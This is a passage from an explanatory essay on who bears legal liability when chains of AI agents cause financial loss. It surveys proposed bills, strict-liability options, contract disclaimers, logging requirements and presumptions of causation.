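It is easily confused with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identifies as S. 5051 of 21 July. The full title of Warner's bill refers to access and transfer, not to liability. Two other proposals are closer in subject. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley). Wu (2026) reported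 on 7 October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

The Singapore paper makes no policy recommendations. The group behind it included lawyers from OpenAI, Google and Meta, though no member spoke for an employer. A majority thought existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. The group also discussed strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. In one version, a single designated firm pays first and then recovers contributions from the rest of the chain. Supporters said this would spare victims a technical dispute they can't afford. Critics said it would treat a firm that tested its agent carefully the same as one that didn't. The members also considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, to a capped sum, or to victims within one or two links of the firm.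 A one-link limit could protect the record service from a claim by the company if the specialist's developer stands between them.

### Terms that pass the loss to the customer

Contracts may determine who bears the loss before any legal doctrine applies. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the orchestrator's developer and the record service use similar terms, the company bears most of its loss, however a court might have assigned fault. For example, if the service charges $50 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees, the company would recover at most $600 of its $40,000 loss under that contract.

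Such terms bind only the parties who agreed to them, so they can't stop a stranger from suing, and some countries, including Singapore, restrict them by statute. The AI LEAD Act would restrict unconscionable liability waivers, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. The IMDA group worried that if every firm in the chain warned that agents may behave unexpectedly and disclaimed the result, the whole risk would end up with the last customer, who knows least about it. A warning is more useful when it is specific. If the company had read "This service does not verify changes of account", it would have known what to check.

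### Missing records or missing rules

Srinivasan thinks the main problem is the lack of records at each handoff, not a gap in the doctrines. She would require a standard way of identifying agents and a log of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. This is largely right for the payment. Few parties could be responsible and the law about them is fairly ordinary, but if the specialist kept no record, the company can't show where the number came from.

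Her rule covers handoffs between agents, but the false number entered through a tool, so the rule would need to be slightly wider to help. A log of the 09:03 handover would show that the specialist reported the number, which could make the specialist's developer look like the number's source.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government that also makes no policy recommendations, separate two problems. One is finding which agent caused an outcome. The other is connecting that agent to an accountable person or organisation, which fails when, for instance, several people's agents share one login. They think mature identity technology can already solve the second problem inside a single organisation. The first can fail for three reasons:

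1. The record is incomplete.
2. The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
3. No decisive step exists, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

Reid and colleagues treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping can solve. That seems too hopeful about the second, because informed readers of full traces have often disagreed about which step was faulty. In the third case, a perfect log would show only that everyone took part. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend assigning accountability to named roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one culprit afterwards. Their interviews with companies suggest that most of the problem is still to come, because deliberately connected systems of agents remain rare. The researchers had not yet seen organisations link different agents across several business functions.

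Records of what happened also can't settle what each party was obliged to do. Du and Chen's auditing experiments suggest this, since changing only the registered duties changed most of the findings about culpability. In Alice's case, there was a readable trace of the agent's reasoning, yet the IMDA group still couldn't agree who should bear a loss that nobody had foreseen. Missing records are the main obstacle in cases like the payment, where the rules are settled but the facts are not. When agents do something nobody asked for, there are no settled rules either.

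Some standards and laws already require record-keeping. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, makes logging the whole chain mandatory, according to Reid and colleagues. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is short compared with the years a claimant usually has to sue.

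The alternative is to let courts presume causation when the records are missing. Srinivasan suggests, as one option, a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. The IMDA group listed presumptions among ideas that need study. The European Commission proposed a presumption for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, although the new Product Liability Directive contains presumptions of its own. American courts have long done something similar. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter show that the shot wasn't his.

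A presumption against the orchestrator's developer would give it a strong reason to sell agents that keep good logs. In the payment case, however, the missing trace belongs to the specialist's developer, so the orchestrator's developer can't produce it to rebut the presumption. A fairer presumption would fall on whichever firm failed to keep the record that the law required of it. If the specialist's developer had no trace of the lookup at 09:01, the court would presume that the specialist had introduced the wrong number. The developer could still rebut this by getting the record service to produce its log.
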